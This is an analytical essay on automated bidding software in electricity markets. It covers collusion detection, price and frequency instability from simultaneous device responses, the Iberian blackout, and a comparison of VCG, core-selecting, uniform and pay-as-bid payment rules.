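Kelly mainly argues that regulators overlook how the software helps competition. Companies entering the market once had to pay for a team of traders, and bidding programs now do much of that work for less money. Fluence looked at 10.5 GW of large batteries whose owners had secured financing by April 2025. It expects newcomers with no experience of bidding such plants to control about 40 per cent of that capacity by the end of 2027. The research on Texas also suggests that software helps competition most when it gives small companies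 the skills of large ones. Restricting the software could therefore protect the companies with the most market power.

### Why the records can't settle the question

An accident can look like a joint plan to someone who sees only the bids and the price. On 20 April 2026, two batteries with different owners dropped out of Queensland's market for the one-second service in the same five minutes. Each can provide the service only while the power it sends to the grid stays within a limit. Neoen's Western Downs Battery was 0.57 MW above its limit, and Akaysha Energy's Brendale Battery was 0.22 MW above its own. Together they removed 234 MW of low-priced capacity, and the price jumped from under $2 to $15,800.

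The reasons companies give for their rebids don't solve this problem. In July 2025 Neoen moved 8 MW to a high price and gave the end of a communications fault as its reason. When the regulator asked for details, Neoen said that reason was a mistake and supplied a commercial one. The Justice and Equity Centre complains in its *Submission in response to the AER's consultation paper* (2026) that nobody can currently tell whether a generator has a legitimate reason to rebid or simply wants more profit. The distinction is hard to draw even in principle, because a battery operator's legitimate reason is often that it expects to earn more later.

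Researchers can't simply compare automated batteries with manual ones because, according to Kelly, every large battery now uses some kind of bidding software. They could instead compare a battery before and after it changed software, or test whether rivals react to an undercut more strongly than their own profit requires. These tests are possible because bids are public, but rebid counts and average prices can't replace them.

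The regulator's reports on extreme prices would also miss the kind of collusion AEMC staff describe. If companies raised the price from $80 to $120 by withholding a tenth of their cheap capacity, no single interval would stand out. Since January 2026, the regulator has reported on at least four significant days it selects each quarter, rather than on every price above $5,000. This is reasonable when spikes are rare, but it makes the record of them less consistent.

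The AER now also collects companies' confidential contracts, which could help explain their bids. Ordinary market power could explain why a company with few contracts withholds capacity. If a company has already sold all its output at a fixed price and still withholds, the regulator should look for another explanation, such as fear of a plant failure, an attempt to raise the price of future contracts, or cooperation with rivals.

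## Unstable prices and grid disturbances caused by simultaneous responses

When many flexible devices react to the same price at the same time, they can make prices swing and strain the grid, even if no device has market power and there is no attempt at manipulation.

### How reactions to one price set the next

Suppose a region has a million home batteries and car chargers that draw less power when the price rises and more when it falls. The operator publishes a price every five minutes, the devices react without submitting bids, and the operator bases the next price on the resulting demand. Each extra megawatt of demand raises the price by 0.05 euros.

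A forecasting error now puts the price 4 euros above the level that would balance supply and demand. If the devices together cut demand by 15 MW for each euro, demand falls 60 MW below its balanced level and the next price is 3 euros too low. Demand then rises to 45 MW above its balanced level, so the following price is 2.25 euros too high. Each deviation is 0.75 times the previous one (15 MW per euro × 0.05 euros per MW), so the swings die out. If the devices respond by 25 MW per euro, the factor is 1.25 and the swings grow.

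| Time since the error | Price deviation at 15 MW per euro | Price deviation at 25 MW per euro |
|---|---|---|
| 0 minutes | +€4.00 | +€4.00 |
| 5 minutes | −€3.00 | −€5.00 |
| 10 minutes | +€2.25 | +€6.25 |
| 15 minutes | −€1.69 | −€7.81 |
| 50 minutes | +€0.23 | +€37.25 |

Even in the unstable case, each device changes its use by only 25 watts per euro. Its reaction to the first error moves the price by five millionths of a euro, so it is effectively a price-taker. Each device does what is best for its owner at the published price. Incentive compatibility therefore doesn't guarantee stability, because it concerns each participant's best choice and not how one price affects the next.

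The swings stop growing when the devices reach their limits. If the whole fleet can move demand by at most 500 MW in either direction, the price ends up alternating between 25 euros too high and 25 euros too low.

The loop exists because the devices react after the operator has set the price. If they had submitted bids in advance showing how much they would buy at each price, the operator could have found the balancing price in a single calculation.

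### When the swings die out

Roozbehani, Dahleh and Mitter (2011), in *Volatility of Power Grids under Real-Time Pricing*, proved a general version of this result. In their basic model, the operator expects demand in the next interval to equal demand in the last one. If *D*(*p*) is demand and *S*(*p*) is supply at price *p*, prices follow

*S*(*p*ₜ₊₁) = *D*(*p*ₜ).

Price elasticity is the percentage by which a quantity changes when the price changes by 1 per cent. Write ε for the elasticity of demand (*D*) or supply (*S*). Prices settle down from any starting point if there is a number θ below 1 such that, at every price,

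|ε*D*(*p*)| / |ε*S*(*p*)| ≤ θ.

In the example, suppliers offer 20 MW more for each extra euro, so the ratio near the balancing price is 15/20 or 25/20, again 0.75 or 1.25. The proof tracks the gap between supply and demand. If demand always reacts less than supply, each price change closes more of the gap than it opens, and the gap shrinks towards zero.

The condition is sufficient but not always necessary. Roozbehani and colleagues give an example in which the ratio reaches 2 at some prices and the market still settles, because part of demand doesn't respond to price. They conclude that real-time pricing for a small share of consumers would not cause serious instability. Instability becomes a concern when a large share responds to prices.

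A stable market can still be very volatile. The theoretical upper limit on volatility is proportional to 1/(1 − θ), so it is five times as high at θ = 0.95 as at θ = 0.75. In one simulated market with five-minute prices, letting consumers react to prices increased volatility 51-fold, and in a milder case it slightly more than doubled volatility.

The model assumes that all participants are price-takers, transmission lines are never congested, generators have no capacity limits, and reserves are plentiful and cost no more than ordinary generation. Real markets are furthest from these assumptions when supply is short. If one more megawatt raises the price by 0.05 euros at noon but by 0.50 euros on an evening when supply is short, the largest stable response falls from 20 MW per euro to 2, and a fleet of devices that was harmless at noon could become destabilising.

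Better forecasting by the operator helps only to a limited extent. Roozbehani and colleagues tried forecasts based on several past intervals instead of one. These forecasts could calm small disturbances at ratios up to about 3, but at ratios above 1.05 they could not make the market settle from every starting point. An operator that knew how the devices would react could presumably do better.

Batteries and cars also differ from the simple consumers in this model because they mostly postpone consumption. A car that skips charging at a high price still has to charge before morning. *Stability Analysis of Wholesale Electricity Markets under Dynamic Consumption Models* (Zhou, Roozbehani and colleagues, 2016) extends the analysis to consumers who take past prices and consumption into account. The market is again stable if a ratio stays below a fixed threshold, but the ratio is now between consumers'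 marginal cost of postponing consumption and suppliers' marginal cost. Taking past consumption into account can make the market more stable if deviating from normal demand costs consumers enough.

A device may also switch straight to full power when the price crosses a threshold. Suppose 300 MW of batteries have thresholds within 2 euros of each other. Across that range they respond by 150 MW per euro, which multiplies a small deviation by 7.5. If their thresholds were spread evenly over 40 euros, the response would be 7.5 MW per euro and the factor 0.375. The same batteries can therefore be stabilising or destabilising, depending on how similar their thresholds are.

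### Overreaction to balancing prices

In Belgium, companies must tell the grid operator, Elia, how much power they will supply or use, and they pay or receive an imbalance price for any deviation. They earn money when their deviation helps the system. Elia encourages such deviations and publishes a provisional price that companies can react to, updated every minute with a delay of about two minutes.

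*Herd Behavior in Decentralized Balancing Models* (Bruninx, Decuyper and colleagues, 2026) used Belgian data for 2023 to simulate what would happen if more batteries followed this price. The added batteries discharged at full power above one price and charged at full power below another. These thresholds depended on how much risk each battery's owner accepted, and did not account for the battery's own effect on the price.

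Adding 200 MW of batteries made large imbalances rarer and cut Elia's balancing costs by about 12.5 per cent. Beyond that, costs rose again, and from 450 MW they were higher than without the added batteries. Too many batteries responded to the same shortage and turned it into a surplus, which Elia then had to correct with reserves.

Profit per megawatt fell as more batteries joined, but responding remained profitable even at 450 MW and above. A learning bidder rewarded for profit would therefore have no reason to stop, even though the batteries together were raising the system's costs. However, once the total reached 100 MW, the most cautious batteries earned more than the moderately cautious ones, perhaps because they acted only when the shortage was large. Profit-seeking bidders might therefore learn some restraint.

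The payment rule also doesn't account for the full size of the swings, because Belgium settles imbalances over 15 minutes and the simulated swings largely cancelled out within that time. If the system alternates between a shortage of 150 MW and a surplus of 150 MW every three minutes, the average over 15 minutes is only 30 MW, but the operator has to correct the full 150 MW each time.

The exact thresholds of 200 and 450 MW depend on the batteries' simple strategy and on conditions in 2023. The simulation also left out reserves shared with neighbouring countries. More sophisticated software could anticipate the other batteries' reactions and hold back, but it would need a good estimate of how many are about to react, and that number isn't public.

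Dutch experience suggests that the problem occurs in real markets as well as in simulations. The Dutch operator TenneT publishes near-real-time data on the balancing power it activates. According to TenneT's *Balance delta*, it classifies a settlement period as regulation state 2 if it had to regulate in both directions. The energy software company Spectral reports that when such periods increased, TenneT lengthened the delay on its data from two minutes to five. They still became 50 per cent more common, and TenneT reversed the change and began adjusting its own dispatch algorithm.

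Overreaction by traders would increase two-way regulation, but the increase alone doesn't prove that they caused it. TenneT also joined a European platform for sharing reserves around the same time, which affected prices. The longer delay wasn't certain to help either. It gives companies less to react to, but those that still react use older information and are more likely to overshoot.

Withholding the data altogether would not end the reactions either. *Study on passive balancing and publication of price information* (Tolstrup, Úbeda and Hebb, 2026), commissioned by the Swedish research organisation Energiforsk, found that companies respond to imbalance prices even where the rules forbid it, because the price itself creates the incentive. It also explains that operators might welcome some of these responses, because many small or unusual devices can't take part in the formal reserve markets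 and are often cheaper than the reserves they replace.

A response that helps the national balance can still overload a local network. *A congestion-dependent imbalance pricing mechanism for regions allowing passive balancing* (2025) warns that simultaneous responses can cause problems where local grids connect to the transmission network. If 1,000 homes on one feeder each start charging a battery at 5 kW during a national surplus, they add 5 MW of load to that feeder.

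### From price swings to grid frequency

A five-minute pricing error costs money, but an imbalance between supply and demand changes the grid's frequency within seconds. European grids run at 50 hertz (Hz), or 50 cycles per second. The frequency rises when generation exceeds demand and falls when generation is too low. The heavy rotating parts of conventional power plants slow these changes by releasing or absorbing energy, an effect called inertia.

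Hartmann, De Din and colleagues (2025), in *Cyber-Physical Systems on the Megawatt Scale*, give the standard equation. If we ignore damping, the frequency *f* changes at a rate of

d*f*/d*t* = *f*₀ Δ*P* / (2*E*),

where *f*₀ is the normal frequency, Δ*P* is the surplus of generation and *E* is the energy stored in the rotating machines. In a grid with 200 gigajoules of stored energy, a sudden surplus of 300 MW raises the frequency by 0.0375 Hz per second. If wind and solar plants replace half of the rotating machines, the frequency rises twice as fast.

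Operators hold reserves to stop such changes. Some reserves react automatically within seconds, and slower ones take over later. Operators base the amount they hold on events such as the failure of a large plant, and many batteries switching together can be just as big.

Suppose 20 batteries of 50 MW each are charging at full power when a new trading interval begins with a much higher price. Each switches to full discharge, a change of 100 MW, over one minute, the fastest its connection agreement allows. Together they add 2,000 MW in that minute. The market has scheduled gas plants to reduce their output by the same amount, but together those plants can reduce it by only 200 MW a minute.

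The surplus is 1,800 MW after the first minute, and supply and demand balance again only once the gas plants have finished adjusting their output. An operator with 1,500 MW of reserves for lowering generation would run out after 50 seconds. If a large factory disconnected then, the operator would have nothing left to offset the lost demand. This can happen even when every battery obeys its own limit, because no limit applies to the batteries combined.

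### Frequency at schedule changes in Europe

Europe has seen a milder form of this for years. Demand and solar output change gradually, but companies trade power in blocks, so many plants change their output at the same time when a new block begins, for example on the hour. The grid frequency then moves sharply until reserves correct it. Engineers call these predictable movements deterministic frequency deviations.

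*Revealing drivers and risks for power grid frequency stability with explainable AI* (2021) shows how much the timing of large frequency deviations depends on the market. In Continental Europe, the largest deviation of the hour usually came in the first five minutes. In Great Britain, large deviations were spread much more widely over the hour, and the Nordic grid was in between.

Europe's day-ahead auction moved from hourly to 15-minute intervals on 1 October 2025, which split each hourly jump into smaller steps. *Impact of Market Reforms on Deterministic Frequency Deviations* (Böttcher, Hartmann et al., 2026) compares the last three months of 2025 with the same months of 2024. European operators treat 75 millihertz (mHz) as the largest acceptable deterministic frequency deviation.

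| Measure, October to December | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Time at least 75 mHz above 50 Hz | 2.23 hours | 0.61 hours |
| Time at least 75 mHz below 50 Hz | 3.49 hours | 1.70 hours |
| Hours with a peak deviation above 100 mHz | 62 | 39 |
| Strength of hourly swings (90th percentile) | 352 mHz² | 185 mHz² |
| Strength of quarter-hourly swings (90th percentile) | 359 mHz² | 467 mHz² |

Changes of similar size occurred in some earlier years, but the improvement doesn't look like part of a general trend. In the three months before the reform, the frequency was outside the 75 mHz limits for almost eight hours, which is comparatively high for that season. The hourly swings weakened while the quarter-hourly ones grew, as we would expect if trading intervals caused them.

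The reform didn't remove the common timetable. Many conventional plants still offer blocks that start and end on the hour, because running for only 15 minutes wouldn't cover their start-up costs. A sharp dip at 22:00 also persisted. Böttcher and colleagues suspect that wind turbines cause it by slowing down to meet night-time noise limits, a simultaneous response unrelated to price.

These deviations are normally harmless, but they use up reserves that the grid may need for something else. In January 2019 a large deviation coincided with a technical fault in the system that controls Continental Europe's frequency. The frequency moved so far that about 1.5 GW of demand had to go offline. The evidence on schedule changes comes from the whole market and doesn't isolate automated bidders. Batteries could make the steps sharper because they follow a new schedule faster than most other plants.

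### Prices and the Iberian blackout

The official investigation into the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025 doesn't support the conclusion that price-driven devices brought down the grid, although the blackout followed a rapid fall in output from renewable plants.

A 49-member expert panel attributed the Iberian blackout to a combination of factors, including oscillations, poor voltage control, rapid output reductions and generator disconnections. Its findings were published by ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European transmission system operators. UKERC's *Reflections From the Iberian Blackout* quotes the panel's finding that the key phenomenon was ineffective voltage control in Spain. Even much higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised with the rest of Europe.

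Voltage can rise too far even when total supply and demand match. Power plants help hold it down by absorbing reactive power, a part of the alternating current that does no useful work but affects voltage. Many Spanish wind and solar plants absorbed reactive power in fixed proportion to their output. If such a plant cuts its output from 100 MW to 50 MW, it absorbs half as much reactive power, and the voltage rises.

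According to Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout*, grid operators had just calmed two episodes of oscillation with measures that also raised the voltage. From 12:32, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. Output from smaller wind and solar units fell by another 208 MW, for reasons investigators could not establish. As the voltage rose, safety equipment disconnected more plants, which raised it further. Spain lost more than 2.5 GW of generation in about 78 seconds, and more than 50 million people lost power.

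Some of the 500 MW may have been a response to prices. Power Magazine lists market signals and schedule changes among the reasons such plants reduce output, but it doesn't attribute any particular share of the drop to them. According to Enlit's *Final ENTSO-E report sheds light on 'multiple factors' that caused Iberia blackout* (2026), the panel mentioned solar plants cutting output quickly after negative prices as an example of a general risk, not as a finding about that day.

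Even if prices explained the whole 500 MW, they would not have been enough to cause the blackout. According to Power Magazine, the panel's simulations indicate that larger reactive power margins could have prevented the cascade. Equipment that could have absorbed more reactive power was available, but operators had to switch it on by hand and ran out of time.

The general risk is real, however. ENTSO-E's *Expert Panel Final Report* (2026), a press briefing on the findings, shows that plants without ramp limits sometimes changed their output about as abruptly as grid equipment being switched on or off. The simple rule described earlier, which stops a solar farm from selling when the forecast price falls below zero, would cause such a change if many farms used it. Each farm would save money, but its owner might never learn how the combined drop in output affected the voltage.

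### Shared software and forecasts

Mistakes by individual bidders tend to cancel out if they are independent. Suppose 100 batteries each miss their ideal output by about 10 MW, some too high and some too low. The typical error of the total is

σ √(*N* + *N*(*N* − 1)ρ),

where *N* is the number of batteries, σ is the typical error of one and ρ is the correlation between any two errors. With no correlation, the total error is 100 MW. With a correlation of only 0.1 it is 330 MW, and if all the batteries make the same mistake it is 1,000 MW. Adding more batteries doesn't help much once their errors are correlated.

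Companies can make correlated errors without sharing private information. They may buy the same weather forecast, read the same price forecast from the operator, or use the same bidding program. If a faulty forecast led Fluence's program to bid even 5 per cent of the 11 GW it supports in Australia incorrectly, the error would be 550 MW. The companies' reactions would vary with their plants, contracts and settings, but a faulty update could reach them all at once.

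A shared forecast can also be wrong because every program acts on it. If all the programs use a forecast of 500 euros at seven in the evening, every battery saves its energy for that hour. The price may then rise at six, when too few batteries are selling, and collapse at seven, when they all are. Each program's plan is sensible for a price-taker, but the forecast does not account for how the other programs respond to it.

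Hartmann and colleagues found that a common practice in control software, scheduling tasks by the clock, has affected grids around the world. They analysed frequency data from nine grids on four continents and found a small oscillation with a period of exactly one minute. They also measured power use on a German research campus and traced a matching pattern to backup batteries for computers. At least one model of these batteries runs a self-test every minute, and several systems set their clocks over the internet.

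Each test uses little power, but many occur at the same point in the minute. In the Nordic grid, the frequency wobble regularly exceeds 10 mHz, enough to activate reserves. The Spanish island of Mallorca had no such pattern in 2019 but did in 2025, after large batteries were installed. Hartmann and colleagues don't rule out that other devices contribute, and they found that the wobble grew in Britain because inertia fell, not because power swings got larger.

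These batteries, which were not reacting to prices, show that devices made by different companies can act at the same time without exchanging messages, because their clocks agree. Electricity markets give bidding software a similar shared time signal, since new prices and trading intervals arrive at fixed times. Staggering the batteries' tests would largely solve the one-minute problem at little cost, but a bidder loses money if it acts long after the price has changed.

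### How storage steadies the grid

Fast storage can also reduce these disturbances. Batteries buy power when it is plentiful and sell it when it is scarce, which evens out prices and supply. The first 200 MW of batteries had this effect in the Belgian simulation.

Studies that ignore the effect of batteries on prices can exaggerate the danger of simultaneous responses. *The overlooked price feedback* (2026) simulates home batteries with and without this effect. When prices don't react, the batteries regularly create new peaks in national demand. Once prices react, demand is smoother than it would be without batteries. When many batteries charge at once, the price rises, so some wait for another hour. The average correlation between two batteries' hourly output falls from 0.88 to 0.54. By the formula for correlated errors, that alone would reduce the fleet's total swings by about a fifth,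 and each battery's own swings also shrink.

The two views conflict less than they seem to. *The overlooked price feedback* calculates equilibrium prices, at which the batteries' plans and the prices are consistent with each other. Roozbehani and colleagues ask whether a market would reach such prices if everyone kept reacting to the last one. An auction that receives the batteries' bids in advance can find the equilibrium directly, whereas devices that react to a published price may keep overshooting the equilibrium. The home-battery simulation also uses hourly steps, so it can't rule out the minute-by-minute swings that appeared in the Belgian simulation.

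Batteries are most clearly stabilising when they respond to frequency instead of price. A battery can measure the frequency at its own connection and raise its output in proportion to any drop. It needs no published data and reduces its response as the frequency recovers, so it is less likely to overshoot than a battery that waits two minutes for a price and then switches to full power. A battery can respond to both price and frequency, but it can't use the same megawatt of capacity for both at once. If it is already discharging at full power because the price is high, it can't raise its output when the frequency falls.

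## Payment rules that reward truthful bids

In the three-generator example, generator B earns 1,200 euros by bidding just under 70 euros per MWh and nothing by bidding its true cost of 40. The operator could use bid mitigation to replace the false bid, but it would need an estimate of B's cost. A different payment rule could instead make it most profitable for B to bid truthfully.

### Paying sellers for the cost they save

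The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) payment gives each seller the cost that its presence saves the rest of the market. To calculate it, the operator finds the cheapest dispatch with all the bids, and then again without the seller in question. Let J₋ᵢ be the lowest total cost without seller *i*, and bⱼ(xⱼ) what seller *j* bid for the quantity xⱼ that it actually sells. Seller *i* receives

pᵢ = J₋ᵢ − Σ bⱼ(xⱼ),

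where the sum covers every seller except *i*.

Without A, the operator would need 60 MWh from B and 40 MWh from C, at a cost of 5,200 euros. With A, it needs only 40 MWh from B and none from C, which costs 1,600 euros, so A receives the difference of 3,600 euros. This equals the cost of the output A replaces, which is 20 MWh from B at 40 euros per MWh and 40 MWh from C at 70. B's output replaces 40 MWh from C, so B receives 2,800 euros.

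| Generator | Sells | Lowest cost without it | Cost of the others when it takes part | VCG payment | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 MWh | €5,200 | €1,600 | €3,600 | €2,400 |
| B | 40 MWh | €4,000 | €1,200 | €2,800 | €1,200 |
| C | 0 MWh | €2,800 | €2,800 | €0 | €0 |

To see why the truth is each seller's best bid, subtract its true cost cᵢ from the payment:

profit = J₋ᵢ − [cᵢ(xᵢ) + Σ bⱼ(xⱼ)].

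The seller's own bid has no effect on J₋ᵢ. The bracket is the total cost of the dispatch, with the seller's own part counted at its true cost. The operator chooses the dispatch with the lowest reported cost, so if the seller bids truthfully, the operator minimises this bracket. A false bid cannot make the bracket smaller. This holds whatever the others bid, so VCG is incentive compatible in the strong sense.

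If A bids 45 euros, for example, the operator runs B at 60 MW and A at 40 MW. A then receives 2,800 euros and makes a profit of 2,000 euros, 400 less than with a truthful bid. This loss equals the extra production cost that A's bid causes. If B bids 69.99 euros, it still receives 2,800 euros, but if it bids 75, it loses the sale.

According to *Core-Selecting Mechanisms in Electricity Markets* (Karaca and Kamgarpour, 2018), VCG is the only payment rule that both produces the cheapest dispatch and makes truthful bidding each bidder's best strategy, whatever the others bid.

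### What buyers pay for truthful bids

In this example, VCG is cheaper for buyers than a uniform price. They pay 6,400 euros under VCG and about 7,000 under a uniform price, because B would then bid just under 70 instead of its cost. With all bids at cost, buyers would pay 4,000 under a uniform price.

In *Rethinking Pricing in Energy Markets*, Caragiannis, Jiang and Skoulakis (2025) construct markets in which Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) pricing costs more than even the worst equilibrium of uniform pricing. The ratio of the two costs grows with the logarithm of the number of producers.

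VCG is expensive because it has to leave each seller at least as much profit as that seller could make under uniform pricing by being the only one to misreport. For B, both amounts are 1,200 euros. In the congested version of the example, only C can supply the last 20 MW in the east. If the operator values unserved demand at a price cap of 1,000 euros per MWh, C's VCG payment is 20,000 euros and its profit is 18,600 euros. C would earn the same profit under uniform pricing by bidding the cap. California's form of bid mitigation would leave it 140 euros. VCG therefore removes C's reason to lie but lets it keep the full profit from its market power.

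These profits can be large. In the *PowerZooJax* simulated market, which uses locational prices, five generating companies together earned £6,900 a day with truthful bids and £395,000 with learned ones. They would have earned £598,000 by bidding the highest permitted markup.

A second problem is that VCG can run a deficit when buyers also submit bids. Suppose one buyer values a megawatt-hour at 100 euros and one seller can produce it for 40. Under VCG, the buyer pays the cost it imposes on others, which is 40 euros, and the seller receives the value it creates for others, which is 100, so the operator is 60 euros short. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no payment rule can always make an exchange efficient, truthful, voluntary and free of deficits at once.

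Karaca and Kamgarpour calculated the operator's balance for a small simulated network in which both buyers and sellers bid. VCG payments left a deficit of $34.80, while locational prices left a surplus of $2.80. An operator could cover a deficit with a charge on every megawatt-hour, but the charge would deter some worthwhile trades.

VCG also takes more computation, because the operator has to solve the dispatch problem again for each successful seller. *Improved learning rates in multi-unit uniform price auctions* (2025) gives complexity as the reason few auctions use it. Ausubel and Milgrom (2004), in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction*, asked why a design popular among academics was rare in practice.

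### Start-up costs and batteries

VCG handles start-up costs better than uniform pricing. If starting B's unit costs 500 euros, the VCG payment is still 2,800 euros, which covers B's total cost of 2,100 euros without a side payment. B also gains nothing by exaggerating. If it claims a start-up cost of 1,000 euros, its payment doesn't change, and if it claims more than 1,200, it loses the sale. JPMorgan, by contrast, earned more from its Californian plants when it claimed higher costs.

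However, VCG pays sellers different prices for the same product. In the example, A receives 60 euros per MWh and B, the more expensive plant, receives 70. Karaca and Kamgarpour note that bidders may find such differences hard to accept and that the law may forbid them. They also note that a truthful seller can lose money if it has costs even when it sells nothing, such as shutdown costs.

Batteries are harder to fit into the rule because VCG assumes that a seller's cost doesn't depend on anyone's bids. If a battery's owner expects to sell at 150 euros tonight because it can push up the evening price, then its true opportunity cost this afternoon is 150 euros. It would truthfully bid 150 in an afternoon VCG auction, so its market power in the evening would raise costs in the afternoon too.

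A single VCG auction for the whole day would avoid part of this problem. Bidders would report their batteries' capacity, losses and wear, and the operator would decide when to use them. But forecasts change during the day, and each update would require a new auction whose results affect the value of the earlier bids.

A simulation of Europe's balancing markets shows how a reform in one market can shift strategic bidding to another. European operators first pay companies to keep capacity ready and then pay them for the energy they deliver. In *Making the most of short-term flexibility in the balancing market*, Poplavskaya, Lago and colleagues (2021) simulated a reform that let extra companies bid for energy without also bidding for capacity. Energy costs fell, but the learning bidders, now expecting less profit from energy, bid more strategically for capacity.

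### Bids that raise other sellers' payments

Under VCG, B's bid does not affect its own payment as long as B sells the same amount, but it does affect A's. If B bids just under 70 euros, replacing A looks more expensive, and A's payment rises from 3,600 to about 4,200 euros. B still receives 2,800, so together they gain about 600 euros, and buyers pay about 7,000 in total. B gains nothing itself from bidding higher, but it would have a reason to do so if A shared the gain or if one company owned both plants.

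C could do far more damage by bidding 1,000 euros instead of 70. It would lose nothing, because it sells nothing at either price. C is the replacement for both A and B, so its higher bid would raise A's payment to 40,800 euros and B's to 40,000. Under uniform pricing, C's bid would have no effect as long as A and B bid their costs.

*Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025) finds that collusion substantially harms VCG only when the group of colluders is large. Two colluders are a large group in a market of three bidders. The finding is also about efficiency, meaning whether the right bidders win. In the example, the right plants still run, and the only harm is that buyers pay more.

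Sellers that would lose the auction can also collude if they make all-or-nothing offers. Suppose plant L can supply all 100 MWh at a cost of 5,000 euros, while plants X and Y can each supply a block of 50 MWh at a cost of 3,000. With truthful bids, L runs and receives 6,000 euros. But if X and Y each bid 500, the operator runs them instead. Without X, the operator would have to use L, so X receives 5,000 minus Y's bid of 500, or 4,500 euros. Y receives the same, and each makes a profit of 1,500. Buyers pay 9,000 euros, and the power costs 1,000 more to produce. The owner of a single 100 MW plant could do this alone by registering it as two bidders, which economists call shill bidding.

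Karaca proved the condition under which VCG is safe from manipulation by losing bidders and shill bidders: the cost saving from adding a seller must never grow as more sellers join. The example violates this condition because adding X saves nothing without Y but a lot with Y. Karaca and Kamgarpour add that the limits of real power networks usually violate it too.

### Core-selecting payments

Karaca and Kamgarpour therefore propose payments from the core. A set of payments is in the core if no group of sellers could have offered the buyers a better deal at the prices those sellers bid. In the last example, L offered to supply everything for 5,000 euros, so X and Y can't receive more than 5,000 between them. Since their true cost is 6,000, they would lose money by displacing L.

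Many sets of payments can satisfy this condition, including those from locational prices and pay-as-bid. Karaca and Kamgarpour choose the one that gives sellers the highest total profit, and break ties by choosing payments close to VCG. They prove that this choice minimises the sum of what individual sellers could gain by misreporting. They also prove that core payments never leave the operator with a deficit, even when buyers also bid.

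The core rule weakens the incentive to bid truthfully. Suppose X and Y have true costs of 1,500 euros each, and L offers to do the same job for 5,000. X and Y should run because together they cost less. VCG would pay them 3,500 each, or 7,000 in total, which is more than L's offer. The core rule pays them 2,500 each. But if Y bids truthfully, X can bid just under 3,500 and receive that amount, because Y needs only 1,500 of the 5,000. X then gains almost 1,000 euros at Y's expense.

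Karaca and Kamgarpour show that, in general, the most a seller can gain by misreporting is the difference between its VCG profit and its core profit. To gain the full amount, it has to know the other bids, and if it bids slightly too high, it loses the sale. For example, if X and Y both bid 3,000, L wins. A learning bidder could still approach the limit by trial and error when its rivals' bids stay the same from day to day.

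Core payments would not stop A and B, however. In the three-generator example, the VCG payments are already in the core, so the new rule pays the same 6,400 euros, and B can still raise A's payment by overbidding. Karaca and Kamgarpour call their rule coalition-proof, but the term covers only groups of losing bidders and individual sellers that bid under several names.

They tested the rule on the Swiss reserve auction for one week of 2014, with the actual bids from 67 plant offers:

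| Payment rule | Total payment |
|---|---|
| Pay-as-bid (the rule in force) | CHF 2.293 million |
| Core-selecting | CHF 2.437 million |
| VCG | CHF 2.529 million |

The comparison probably makes pay-as-bid look too cheap relative to the other two rules. Companies made these bids for a pay-as-bid auction, so the bids presumably included a markup that the other rules would have reduced. If we treat the bids as truthful, the CHF 92,000 difference between the last two rows, about 4 per cent of the payments, is the most that sellers could gain in total by misreporting one at a time.

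The core-selecting calculation took 11 minutes and the VCG calculation almost 10. Both are fast enough for a weekly auction but too slow for a market that clears every five minutes. Faster computers and parallel calculations would reduce these times.

### Uniform pricing or pay-as-bid

In practice, regulators mostly choose between uniform pricing and pay-as-bid, neither of which guarantees truthful bids. Vanelli, Como and Fagnani (2025), in *How competitive are pay-as-bid auction games?*, report that day-ahead markets usually use uniform pricing, while balancing markets often use pay-as-bid. High European prices reopened the debate in 2021, when the EU's energy regulators considered alternatives to uniform pricing. The European Commission argues that pay-as-bid would not lower prices, because producers would bid what they expect the clearing price to be.

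The example shows that this is only partly true. Suppose A and B both bid just under 70 euros in a pay-as-bid auction, with A slightly cheaper. A sells 60 MWh, and B sells 40 and earns 1,200 euros. B can earn more by undercutting A and selling 60. A then undercuts B, and the bids keep falling. At 60 euros, B would earn 1,200 from selling 60 MWh, no more than it can earn by selling 40 at just under 70. B therefore raises its bid back to just under 70, A follows, and the cycle starts again. Buyers pay between 6,000 and 7,000 euros, compared with about 7,000 under uniform pricing.

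The difference arises because a low bid doesn't reduce A's payment under uniform pricing. A can bid 20, so low that B cannot profitably undercut it, and still receive B's price of 70. Under pay-as-bid, A has to bid close to 70 to be paid that much, which gives B an incentive to undercut it. Klemperer (2002) similarly warned that uniform-price auctions are very vulnerable to collusion and deter new competitors.

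Caragiannis and colleagues prove a general version for markets with fixed demand in which each producer submits a single price. The highest average equilibrium price is never higher under pay-as-bid than under uniform pricing, and is lower in most markets. This result compares only the worst equilibria, and uniform pricing can have a better one. They also show that no payment rule beats uniform pricing, pay-as-bid or VCG in every market.

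Vanelli and colleagues similarly find that pay-as-bid can come arbitrarily close to perfect competition in a model where producers submit whole offer curves and buyers use less as the price rises. Each producer does best by offering almost no electricity below the expected clearing price and its full quantity at that price. But the model assumes that producers know demand exactly.

Lower prices can come with higher production costs. Whenever B undercuts A, the operator runs the wrong plant at full output and wastes 400 euros. Vanelli and colleagues also note that pay-as-bid favours companies that predict the market well, whereas a small generator needs no forecast under uniform pricing.

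### How learning bidders respond to the payment rule

Early evidence on learning bidders came from online advertising auctions. Bidders in these auctions are buyers, so they collude by bidding low rather than high. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid, as in pay-as-bid. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the runner-up's bid, which is also the VCG payment when a single item is sold.

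*Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (Banchio and Skrzypacz, 2022) reports experiments in which two Q-learning programs bid for an item worth 1 to each of them. After a million auctions, bids were close to the competitive level in the second-price format but averaged 0.24 in the first-price format. A first-price winner pays less by outbidding its rival as narrowly as possible, so each time the programs experimented with other bids, they tended to settle on low ones again.

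The low bids disappeared when the programs also learned the lowest bid that would have won. The programs could then work out what every other bid would have earned and update all their estimates at once. This is a further argument for publishing past bids in electricity markets, even with a delay.

Later work made the finding look less general. Bichler, Gupta and Oberlechner (2023), in *Revenue in First- and Second-Price Display Advertising Auctions*, reproduced the low bids but found that they vanished with other learning settings or when Q-learning programs faced different algorithms. *Designing Auctions when Algorithms Learn to Bid* tested several types of bidder and found that the auction format made almost no difference with simple Q-learning. Second-price auctions raised more revenue when the learners were more sophisticated, and first-price auctions raised more when programs spread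 a fixed budget over many auctions. Among learners without a budget, the number of bidders mattered more than the format.

These results don't apply directly to uniform-price electricity auctions because B sets its own price there, while the winner of a second-price advertising auction never does.

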